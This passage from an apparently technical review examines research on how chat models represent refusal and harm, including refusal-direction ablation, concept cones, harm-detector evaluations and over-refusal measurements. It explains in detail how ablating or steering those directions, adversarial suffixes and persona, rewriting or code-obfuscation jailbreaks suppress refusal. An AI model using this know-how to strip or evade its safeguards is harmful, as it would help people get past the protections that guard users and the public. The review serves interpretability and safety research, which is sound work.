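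The study used an unusual direction, the top principal component of differences between short phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaged over all tokens at half the model's depth. The usual method compares whole requests at the post-instruction tokens, and most of the requests in both classes are imperative. Some of the nine models are also base models that almost never refuse. The study shows that contrasting phrases can yield a direction that mostly reflects grammar, but it did not test whether that direction controls refusal.

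A second direction, computed from pairs such as "bomb" and "candle" with the grammar held constant, still tracked grammatical form. The study suggests that harmfulness may not be linearly encoded. However, this direction was also a principal component, so it may not capture the average difference between harmful and harmless content.

Other evidence suggests that activations encode more than a prompt's surface features. Bosco and Srinivasan used a version of XSTest in which harmful and benign prompts have matching surface features. A classifier given only those features did little better than chance, but one trained on Falcon-Mamba's activations could still separate the prompts. An earlier forum post, *Refusal mechanisms*, controlled for grammar in experiments on Llama 2 by changing only the object of the sentence "Tell me how to make a …".

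### Latent Guard

If activations at the last instruction token encode harm regardless of what the model does, they could reveal harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score $s(x)$ over the layers at that token and flags a prompt if the average is at least zero. On prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests, which is further evidence that it differs from refusal.

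Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 2,248 reworded requests. Some were harmful requests with innocuous or persuasive wording, and others were harmless requests made to sound alarming. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 23% |
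| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's score at the last post-instruction token | 44% |

The best detector in the table performed about the same as an ordinary refusal direction, so it probably measures the model's inclination to refuse. Part of its advantage comes from refusals that phrase matching missed. Phrase matching had counted 135 replies to harmful requests as answers, but only 13 of them gave harmful help.

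At the last instruction token, the signal is mostly independent of the model's behaviour but not very robust. Linear classifiers trained on activations at that token, with 2,000 examples per class, did better than Latent Guard. Overall, they did only about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which don't use the chat model's activations, but they had a clear advantage on persuasive prompts in all 15 models.

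Other detectors based on activations have also achieved high scores. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a small network on the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The network reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.5% on the AEGIS 2.0 safety dataset, compared with 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. Such scores may drop when prompts are reworded. Every detector that Mishra and colleagues tested, including the one based on word frequencies, was nearly perfect on prompts that resembled the training data.

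### Persona and the final decision

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that later layers do not always carry out a decision to refuse, although they should if the refusal direction encodes that decision. The study computed a "compliant persona" vector from the contrast between system prompts that tell the model to share everything and prompts that tell it to withhold information. It added this vector at layer 20 while the model responded to 313 harmful prompts.

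| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| The same, with the refusal vector added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| The same, with the refusal vector added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona vector added, then its direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona vector added, then its direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona vector added, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

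In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona vector lowered the refusal rate from 69% to 32%. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not simply that direction reversed. The paper concludes that persona acts in late layers, after the model has computed refusal, and determines whether the model expresses it.

The evidence for such a gate is weaker than the table suggests. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 undoes the addition at that layer, so refusal should return whatever the mechanism. Removing it at layer 18 did not restore refusal, but layer 18 comes before the addition, so removal there could not have undone it. The contrasting system prompts also explicitly instruct the model to answer or refuse, so the vector may represent an instruction to comply more than a persona. In addition, 56% of the steered Llama replies were neither refusals nor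 harmful answers, and were typically incoherent or off-topic.

Adding the refusal vector at layer 14 did not restore refusal, which would make sense if the direction there is an input to later steps rather than a final decision. But the reference length used to scale the vectors probably grows with depth, so the vector added at layer 14 may have been too small. The experiments also don't show that normal refusals depend on persona, and ablating a persona direction in OLMo-3 barely affected refusal.

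An experiment on GPT-OSS-20B gives more direct evidence that the model's state at the end of the prompt does not fully determine whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson started the model's written reasoning with an analysis that presented the request as either harmful or acceptable. The harmful framing made the model refuse all seven benign requests tested, and the acceptable framing made it answer six of ten harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

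## One direction, several directions or a cone

Since 2024, researchers have found many directions that control refusal within a single model. Whether this is evidence against the single-direction claim, as some present it, depends on how strong one takes that claim to be.

### What would refute the single-direction claim

Read as an existence proof, the result of Arditi and colleagues means that each of the 13 models has at least one direction that passes both the removal and the addition test. Finding a second such direction does not contradict this. But the phrase "a single direction" also suggests stronger claims, and different evidence would refute each of them:

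| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| At least one direction controls refusal of harmful requests | A model in which a thorough search finds no such direction |
| Only one direction does | A second direction that works and is not almost parallel to the first |
| The same direction controls every kind of refusal | A kind of refusal that survives its removal |
| The model itself relies on only one direction | Several signals that each contribute to ordinary refusals |

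One failed ablation doesn't refute the first claim, because another layer, token position or set of prompts might yield a direction that works.

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control a behaviour reliably. The steering dimensionality was 1 for refusals that come from safety training, although several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions did not reliably capture the full range of behaviour. These results support the first claim and are evidence against the second and third.

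### Concept cones

Working directions might be scattered, or they might fill a whole region. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for regions with the shape of a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their coefficients cannot be negative, because subtracting a basis vector would work against refusal. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane, and in three it resembles the corner of a room. It counts as a concept cone for refusal only if every direction in it meets the two conditions for a refusal direction: refusal scales steadily with $\alpha$, and ablating the direction leaves responses to harmless prompts unchanged.

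The earlier example of a model that refuses when its projections onto $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 4 has such a cone. Take a direction at an angle $\theta$ from $a$ towards $b$. Ablating it from the harmful activation $(3, 3)$ leaves a sum of

$$3\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is at most 3 for any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so the model complies. Adding 5 units along the same direction to a harmless prompt raises the sum by at least 5, so the model refuses. Every direction between $a$ and $b$ passes both tests, yet the model bases its decision on one number. A cone is therefore evidence against a unique direction, but not against a single refusal signal.

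To find a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues extend Refusal Direction Optimization from one vector to a basis:

1. Start with $N$ random basis vectors.
2. Sample unit vectors evenly from the cone, and compute the ablation, addition and retain losses for them. Compute the same losses for the basis vectors.
3. Adjust the basis by gradient descent, then restore the right angles with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. Repeat until the losses stop improving.
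4. From the last 20 versions, choose a basis in which every basis vector works. If there is none, choose the basis whose sampled directions work best.

The basis vectors have their own loss because they lie at the edges of the cone, where performance fails first. The cosine between a basis vector and the centre of the cone is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.45 in five. With each added dimension, directions further from the centre must therefore still work.

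### The test with 256 directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, ablating them one at a time and measuring the attack success rate. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

Five dimensions is a high estimate for the smaller models. In every Qwen size, the worst sampled directions became much less effective as the cone's dimension rose, most quickly in the smallest models. In Gemma 2 2B, the worst directions became sharply less effective at five dimensions. A cone that contains failing directions does not meet the definition. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for such cones, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Causing refusal by adding sampled directions was easier, and nearly all of them worked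 even in high-dimensional cones.

Sampling also provides little information about the cone's edges. In five dimensions, only about five of 256 evenly sampled directions would fall within 18 degrees of a basis vector.

Another experiment tested whether the directions in a cone have different effects. The researchers sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. As a baseline, they ablated a single optimised direction and sampled the same number of replies at random. With few samples, using several directions gave the higher attack success rate, so the directions seem to work on somewhat different prompts. With many samples, the advantage could no longer be distinguished from random variation in the replies.

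### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Ablating a direction $v$ can affect a perpendicular direction $r$ in later layers. The ablation itself leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged, but later layers are not linear and can turn a signal along $v$ into one along $r$. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next MLP adds 2 along $r$ whenever the component along $v$ exceeds 1. The component along $r$ then rises to 3, but if an experimenter ablates $v$ first, it stays at 1.

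Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the mean difference, then tracked the cosine between each direction and the activations of 128 harmful prompts at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ in the set under study,

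$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been absent from all earlier layers too. The researchers added a loss that penalises squared violations of these equations in the first 90% of layers. With it, they found several refusal directions in turn, each nearly independent of the mean difference and of the directions before it. Ablating any of them worked better than ablating a random vector, though the later ones were less effective.

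In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional independent direction ablated, and ablating four or more together raised it further than ablating the mean difference did. Ablating mean differences from several layers together brought no such gain. The independent directions thus seem to capture different parts of what produces refusal. But ablating one mean-difference vector raised attack success more than ablating any tested combination of three independent directions, which fits the original existence claim well.

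Representational independence does not establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Suppose the harmful activation in the two-direction example also has a component of 30 at right angles to both $a$ and $b$. Ablating $a$ then leaves the cosine with $b$ at about 0.10, and ablating $b$ does the same for $a$. The two directions are therefore very nearly representationally independent, but they still contribute to the same sum. The researchers also note that optimising all their directions towards the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

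The researchers also tested whether the model itself uses these directions or whether they matter only when someone intervenes on its activations. They trained adversarial suffixes both to elicit compliance and to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it. Input text alone can therefore suppress the direction, although the training for compliance might account for much of the success.

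### Eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance

The cone experiments all concern harmful requests. Joad and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same direction when it declines for other reasons. They took 11 categories of requests from four datasets. Seven concern safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

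For each category, they computed a mean difference from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. Cosines between the resulting directions in Gemma 2 9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging their published values by group shows a clear pattern:

| Pair of categories | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or content policy | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both about ability or unclear requests | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
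| One of each | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Sampling noise does not explain the differences, since repeated estimates for the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Topic does not seem to explain them fully either. Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to compute some directions, keeping the topic but inviting another kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect.

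It is harder to infer from the cosines what the categories share, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of benign prompts. If two category averages and the benign average are all equally far apart, the two directions form a 60-degree angle and have a cosine of 0.5, whether or not they have anything to do with refusal. A typical cosine of 0.5 could therefore come from the shared benign set alone, so it is not enough to show that the categories share a refusal component.

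### Steering along the 11 directions

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-7B along each direction. Their test set has 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and by design the unsteered model refuses half of each. At the strengths they chose, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed Qwen's refusal rates, leaving them at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for benign ones.

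Similar results at such high strengths prove little, because any two directions that make a model refuse everything look alike. The sweep over lower strengths in Gemma is more informative. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, then the share of benign ones:

| Steering strength | Safety and content directions | Ability and unclear-request directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97%, 21–29% | 89–95%, 20–24% |
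| 30 | 95–99%, 56–82% | 91–96%, 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100%, 96–100% | 94–100%, 47–71% |
| 100 | 100%, 98–100% | 98–100%, 88–97% |

Safety directions need less strength than the other directions to cause the same amount of over-refusal, but at equal over-refusal the two groups produce similar refusal rates on harmful prompts. At about 65% over-refusal, Gemma refused 95% to 98% of harmful prompts when steered along the crime, hate speech and XSTest directions at strength 30, and 95% to 100% when steered along the directions for human-like questions and impossible tasks at strength 60. This supports the claim that the two groups' trade-offs are nearly identical.

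The test is not very demanding, since Gemma refused most harmful prompts at every strength. Llama shows more of a difference. At a strength of 1.0, over-refusal was 30% to 34% for all 11 directions, but refusal of harmful prompts was 56% to 60% along the safety directions and 46% to 55% along the others. The safety directions are somewhat more selective there. (Both sweeps have another problem. Gemma's benign refusals at strength 10 and Llama's at strength 0 are far below the 50% that the design implies, so the sweeps may have used different test prompts from the main experiment.)

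The directions differ more in the reasons the steered model gives. A language-model judge sorted replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction by reason. In Gemma, every reply along the direction for human-like questions was a refusal that cited the model's own limits, even the reply to a question about stealing from an elderly woman. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that called the request unclear (76%), and the crime direction mostly produced appeals to safety or ethics (88%). Llama's replies were less distinct. For example, safety was the most common reason (48%) along its direction for human-like questions.

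### Latents that the categories share

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder latents associated with them. For each category, they ranked the 16,384 latents at a given layer of Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000.

They found that any two of the 11 lists share at least 731 latents, where random lists would share about 61. They also report that 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. That cannot be right, because in their own pairwise comparisons two categories share only 767 latents at layer 20, and the set common to all 11 can't be larger than that.

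Even this overlap may exaggerate how much the categories share. An autoencoder activates few latents at a time. If fewer than 1,000 were more active on the refused prompts, the rest of each list would be latents with no difference in activity, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would add the same ones to every list. The comparison also uses far more latents than the ten per category that Joad and colleagues use for steering.

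Steering with those ten latents gives better evidence that they matter. Adding their averaged directions raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts to between 71% and 100%, but also increased over-refusal. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a reusable core plus a long tail of latents for particular topics and styles, such as harassment in the hate speech data and translating audio in the data on impossible tasks.

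### What the ablation results show

The ablation results seem to contradict the steering results, which suggest that the directions are interchangeable. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction at every layer and counted how many previously refused prompts from all 11 categories the model no longer refused. In their main table, most single-category directions removed few refusals, while a direction from mixed categories removed 69.5% to 87.1%. They take this as evidence of a shared core that only a mixture of categories captures.

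The appendix does not support that reading of the last row. It gives these results:

| Refusals removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single categories, range in the main table | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| "Mixed" direction in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Equal mix of all categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Mix filtered for short questions and clear refusals, average of five samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
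| Selected WildGuardMix prompts only | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The 87.1% for Qwen is the same as the result for prompts from only WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, so it does not come from a mixture. The other two figures match the best of five samples from the filtered mix. The main table's caption describes an equal mix of the categories, but that mix removed fewer than half of refusals on average.

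Mixing categories does not separate the successful directions from the others. WildGuardMix supplied both one of the best directions for Qwen and one of the weak single-category directions, which removed 12.5%. The choice of benign prompts may matter more, since all the mixed directions use the same selected set as the successful WildGuardMix direction, while the single-category directions use others.

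Ablating the weak directions failed even within their own categories. In Gemma, ablating the direction for professional advice removed no refusals from a test pool that included requests for such advice. The Llama results may overstate the effect of the weak directions, because the appendix describes the test pool as prompts that a Qwen model refuses, and Llama may have answered some of them without any intervention.

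None of this refutes the 13-model result, even though Llama-3 8B and Qwen-7B are in both studies. Arditi and colleagues chose each vector for its measured effect under ablation and tested it on harmful requests only. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a mean difference in Gemma 2 9B, the model where every single-category direction failed, attack success rose from 0.3% to 79.1%. In another experiment by Joad and colleagues, one safety direction eliminated Gemma's refusals for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics.

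The same experiment does limit the third claim in the table at the start of this section. Gemma originally refused every prompt in the four categories about ability and unclear requests, and it still refused 34% to 45% of them after the safety direction was ablated. Ablation removed more than half of the refusals, so the categories are related, but one safety direction does not fully control them.

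### Several aligned directions

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (AAAI 2026) argues that several closely related directions describe refusal better than one. A self-organising map summarises a cloud of points with a small grid of representative points. The researchers fitted one to the activations of harmful prompts and subtracted the harmless average from each grid point. The resulting directions were moderately or strongly aligned, unlike the perpendicular vectors of a concept cone. In all eight models, ablating several of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the single mean difference.

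The gap was small in some models and very large in others, but the comparison favours the set of directions. The researchers tested hundreds of combinations for attack success and chose the best, without a comparable search for the single direction. Their single-direction baseline also looks weak. Its attack success rate in Llama-3 8B was 15%, while Wollschläger and colleagues reached about 80% with one direction in the same model, though with different prompts and a different judge. Removing several directions also removes more of the activation. In Llama-2 7B, the spread among harmful prompts fell from 5.85 to 1.25, so the edit erased much of what distinguishes these prompts from each other as well as from harmless ones.

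### How one control can coexist with many representations

A simple model reconciles most of these findings. Suppose refusal depends on one score, the projection of the activation onto a unit vector $w$. Each category $k$ of request shifts the activation by

$$\delta_k = 3w + 3p_k$$

where the $p_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to $w$ and to each other. The part along $w$ determines whether the model refuses, and $p_k$ affects the reason it gives.

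The cosine between any two of these shifts is 0.5. Adding any one of them raises the score by the same amount, so they all have the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction matters more for ablation. Removing the direction of $\delta_1$ from an activation with the shift $\delta_2$ lowers its score only from 3 to 1.5, which may still be enough for a refusal. Ablating the average of all 11 shifts brings the score to 0 for every category. Because all these directions affect one score, many of them can cause refusal in this model, and ablating a single well-chosen direction can remove it.

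The overlapping circuits in *What Drives Representation Steering?* are some independent evidence for such a common pathway.

The model does not explain all the results. It predicts that intervening on a category's own direction should remove that category's refusals, which did not happen in Gemma. It also cannot explain the general refusals that Wang and colleagues could not capture with five dimensions, unless several scores control them. Refusals for lack of knowledge, which *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* treats separately, may also need their own score.

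The direction that separates refused benign requests from answered ones is also missing from the 11 that Joad and colleagues steered with, and it is almost perpendicular to the standard refusal direction. They label their XSTest direction over-refusal, but it contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variance in activations takes substantially more principal components for refusals of benign requests than for refusals of harmful ones. That could mean over-refusal has a more complex representation, or only that the benign prompts that trigger it are more varied.

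## Jailbreak vectors and what attacks do to activations

Most of the directions described so far come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Jailbreaks also let researchers compare different presentations of the same request. Researchers use this comparison to compute two kinds of vector that are easy to confuse.

### Attempted and successful jailbreaks

A jailbreak vector is the average activation on jailbroken versions of requests, including those that failed, minus the average on the plain versions. A jailbreak-success direction is the average activation on attempts that worked minus the average on attempts that failed.

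Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for refusal and one for role-play style, and the model refuses whenever the refusal number is at least 4. Someone wraps four harmful requests in a role-play:

| Request | Plain version | Role-play version | Reply to the role-play version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(6, 0)$ | $(2, 8)$ | Complies |
| 2 | $(6, 0)$ | $(2, 8)$ | Complies |
| 3 | $(6, 0)$ | $(6, 8)$ | Refuses |
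| 4 | $(6, 0)$ | $(6, 8)$ | Refuses |

The jailbreak vector is $(4, 8) - (6, 0) = (-2, 8)$. Most of its length comes from style, which had no effect on the outcome, and its cosine with a pure reduction in refusal is 0.24. The success direction is $(2, 8) - (6, 8) = (-4, 0)$, which has no style component.

If all four attempts had failed as requests 3 and 4 did, the jailbreak vector would be $(0, 8)$. It would still detect attempts perfectly, but it would contain no information about why jailbreaks work.

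A success direction can also reflect style if it is computed from pooled attacks with different success rates. For example, if we add a third number for code-like style, and role-play works in 90 of 100 attempts and code in 10 of 100, the successes average $(2, 7.2, 0.8)$ and the failures $(6, 0.8, 7.2)$. The difference is $(-4, 6.4, -6.4)$, which has a cosine of 0.40 with a pure reduction in refusal. A classifier that only recognised role-play would predict success with 90% accuracy. Comparing successes with failures of the same attack type avoids the problem.

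### Vectors for 25 types of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied jailbreak vectors in four chat models, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. If $J_k(t)$ is request $t$ rewritten with jailbreak type $k$, the vector for that type is

$$j_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[x\big(J_k(t)\big) - x(t)\Big]$$

The vectors for different jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. This does not establish a common mechanism, because every vector is computed by subtracting the same average activation for plain requests. That alone could produce a cosine similarity of about 0.5, as with the 11 refusal categories. The jailbreak types could also share a feature irrelevant to their success, such as longer prompts.

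The steering experiment by Ball and colleagues is better evidence. They took jailbreak attempts that had worked and reran them while subtracting a vector computed from a different type of jailbreak. The success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and about 14% on average, compared with 57% to 71% with a random vector. They suggest that different types of effective jailbreak may work through similar internal mechanisms.

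The starting rate is 100% only because the experiment left out failed jailbreak attempts, so it does not show how subtraction affects attempts that the model already refuses. Some of the successes must have been fragile, since even subtracting a random vector eliminated 29% to 43% of them. The random vector is therefore a fairer baseline than 100%, and the gap from that baseline is still large.

The test sets were also small, with 20 successful examples per type and 240 to 280 prompts per model. If none of 20 attempts succeeds after steering, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The averages are more reliable than the results for single pairs of types.

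The toy example shows how a vector that is mostly style can still work against another type of attack. With the third number included, the role-play vector is $(-2, 8, 0)$. Subtracting it from a successful code attack at $(2, 0, 8)$ gives $(4, -8, 8)$. Subtracting the vector's small refusal part raises the first number from 2 to 4, which is just enough for a refusal. Subtracting the style part doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

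This may also explain a result in the paper's appendix. The "italian" jailbreak type rarely worked, yet subtracting its vector reduced the success of other types. An attack can lower the refusal number from 6 to 5 on every request and never succeed. Its vector would still contain that reduction, and subtracting a large enough multiple of it would restore refusal against other types.

### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm

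Ball and colleagues proposed a possible common mechanism in which jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of a request as harmful. They found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced how strongly activations expressed a harmfulness direction. But the size of the reduction had no clear relation to how often a type of jailbreak worked.

There are several possible reasons for this. If refusal depends on a threshold, lowering the signal further below it does not make the attack more effective. Models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attack can suppress refusal without hiding the harm. And a heavily encoded request might look harmless because the model cannot decode it, in which case the model cannot give a harmful answer either.

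Other studies disagree about how much of the harm signal survives. The harmfulness direction of Zou and colleagues remained accurate under successful jailbreaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports the opposite for a linear classifier in a middle layer. The classifier scored a random plain harmful prompt above a random benign one 93.3% of the time (an AUROC of 0.933). At its chosen threshold, it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to its target.

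The classifier also responds to features other than harm, so a collapsed score does not prove that the model no longer represents the harm. A threshold that blocked 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the benign prompts in the test benchmark. Harmless prompts from different collections can therefore score very differently, and part of the drop under attack could come from unfamiliar style.

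### What an adversarial suffix changes

Arditi and colleagues examined how an adversarial suffix changes Qwen 1.8B's activations relative to the refusal direction. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests. They measured the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at the last token before the reply.

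The random suffix is a necessary control because extra text can lower the cosine with the refusal axis without affecting refusal. In the toy example, the plain request $(6, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 and the failed role-play $(6, 8)$ has a cosine of 0.6, although both have a refusal number of 6.

The cosine similarity with the refusal direction stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced what these heads wrote to that direction and shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This suggests that the heads write less to the refusal direction because they receive less information about the harmful content.

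The study covers one model and one suffix. It measures the change in attention without intervening on it, so it doesn't show whether redirecting the heads back to the request would restore refusal.

A much larger study supports the link between the refusal direction and suffix attacks. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests in each of four models. They tested every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimised for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. All the attacks are of one type, so the successes and failures differ much less in style.

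For a refusal direction $r$, a request $p$ and a suffix $s$, they define the suffix push as

$$\text{push} = x(p) \cdot r - x(p + s) \cdot r$$

The push is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change at right angles to $r$. In the toy example, a successful role-play has a push of 4 and a failed one has a push of 0, and both have an orthogonal shift of 8.

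The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success from these measurements and from the request's own projection onto $r$. Each coefficient gives the change in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation:

| Predictor of success | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of the plain request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
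| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by about 37 in Llama 2. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the plain request's projection mattered more. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects with inconsistent signs. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one for which the suffix was optimised explained at most 5% of the variance.

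These results are compatible with the earlier finding that the drop in harmfulness does not predict success, because they concern the refusal direction within one type of jailbreak, whereas the earlier finding compared harmfulness across types. The suffix study is correlational, but it makes the right comparison.

### Attack types on the harmfulness and refusal plane

If jailbreaks can suppress either harmfulness or refusal, one axis is not enough to describe them. Chua and colleagues therefore plotted successful jailbreaks on a plane, with harmfulness measured at the end of the request and refusal measured just before the reply. They compared three types of attack: persona framing, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions; semantic rewriting, which rephrases the request so that it sounds legitimate; and code obfuscation, which hides the request in a programming task.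 In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found this pattern:

| Prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Semantic rewriting | Negative | Active | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Weak |

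The persona result is consistent with the model detecting the harm but answering anyway. Rewritten requests scored as less harmful than ordinary harmless requests in nearly every layer, perhaps because they resemble educational questions. Code attacks looked much like harmless prompts.

The last column suggests that the model often detects harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't detect harm in the request. Chua and colleagues argue that this happens too late to change the course of the reply. However, they measured each group at the reply token where its signal peaked, which overstates the signal's typical strength.

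The model complied with semantically rewritten prompts even though the refusal direction was active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks must suppress refusal. One possible explanation is that the direction, taken from layer 27, accompanies refusal without controlling it. That layer is 84% of the way through the model, beyond the 80% limit that Arditi and colleagues set when choosing a direction.

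The plot also includes only successful attacks, so a persona prompt's position could reflect the usual effect of persona framing rather than what makes some persona prompts succeed. Separating the two would require including failed attacks of each type.

The pattern was less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B. Code attacks again overlapped with harmless prompts, but successful persona and rewriting attacks had moderate to high values on both axes. Across five model families, the directions measured during the reply replicated more consistently than the separation between harmfulness and refusal measured before the reply.

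Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts, so that suppressing only one would no longer be enough. If the plane explains why attacks work, this should help least against code obfuscation, which leaves almost no signal to strengthen. The table compares the result in Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Coupled directions |
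|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, semantic rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Attack success, persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, code obfuscation | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refusal of benign XSTest prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Code obfuscation was indeed the hardest attack to stop. But it was also the hardest for ordinary fine-tuning, which did not use the directions, so this is weak evidence for the geometric explanation. The clearest benefit of coupling was less over-refusal.

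### Predicting success on unseen attacks

If a direction captures a common cause of jailbreak success, it should predict whether new types of attack succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. Their dataset has 10,800 prompts, presumably 10,500 attack prompts plus the 300 plain requests. They ran the prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used the HarmBench classifier to label each attempt as a success or a failure.

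Three classifiers were trained to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any reply. One was linear, and the other two were small neural networks, which can also use non-linear patterns. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures. When the test prompts came from the same attack types as the training prompts, accuracy was over 80% in three language models and at least 70% in the other two.

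The researchers then took the ten most successful attack types and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted type averaged under 70% in most models and was often worse than guessing. Ministral 8B, the only model without explicit safety training, was the exception. The neural networks transferred to omitted attack types no more reliably than the linear classifier.

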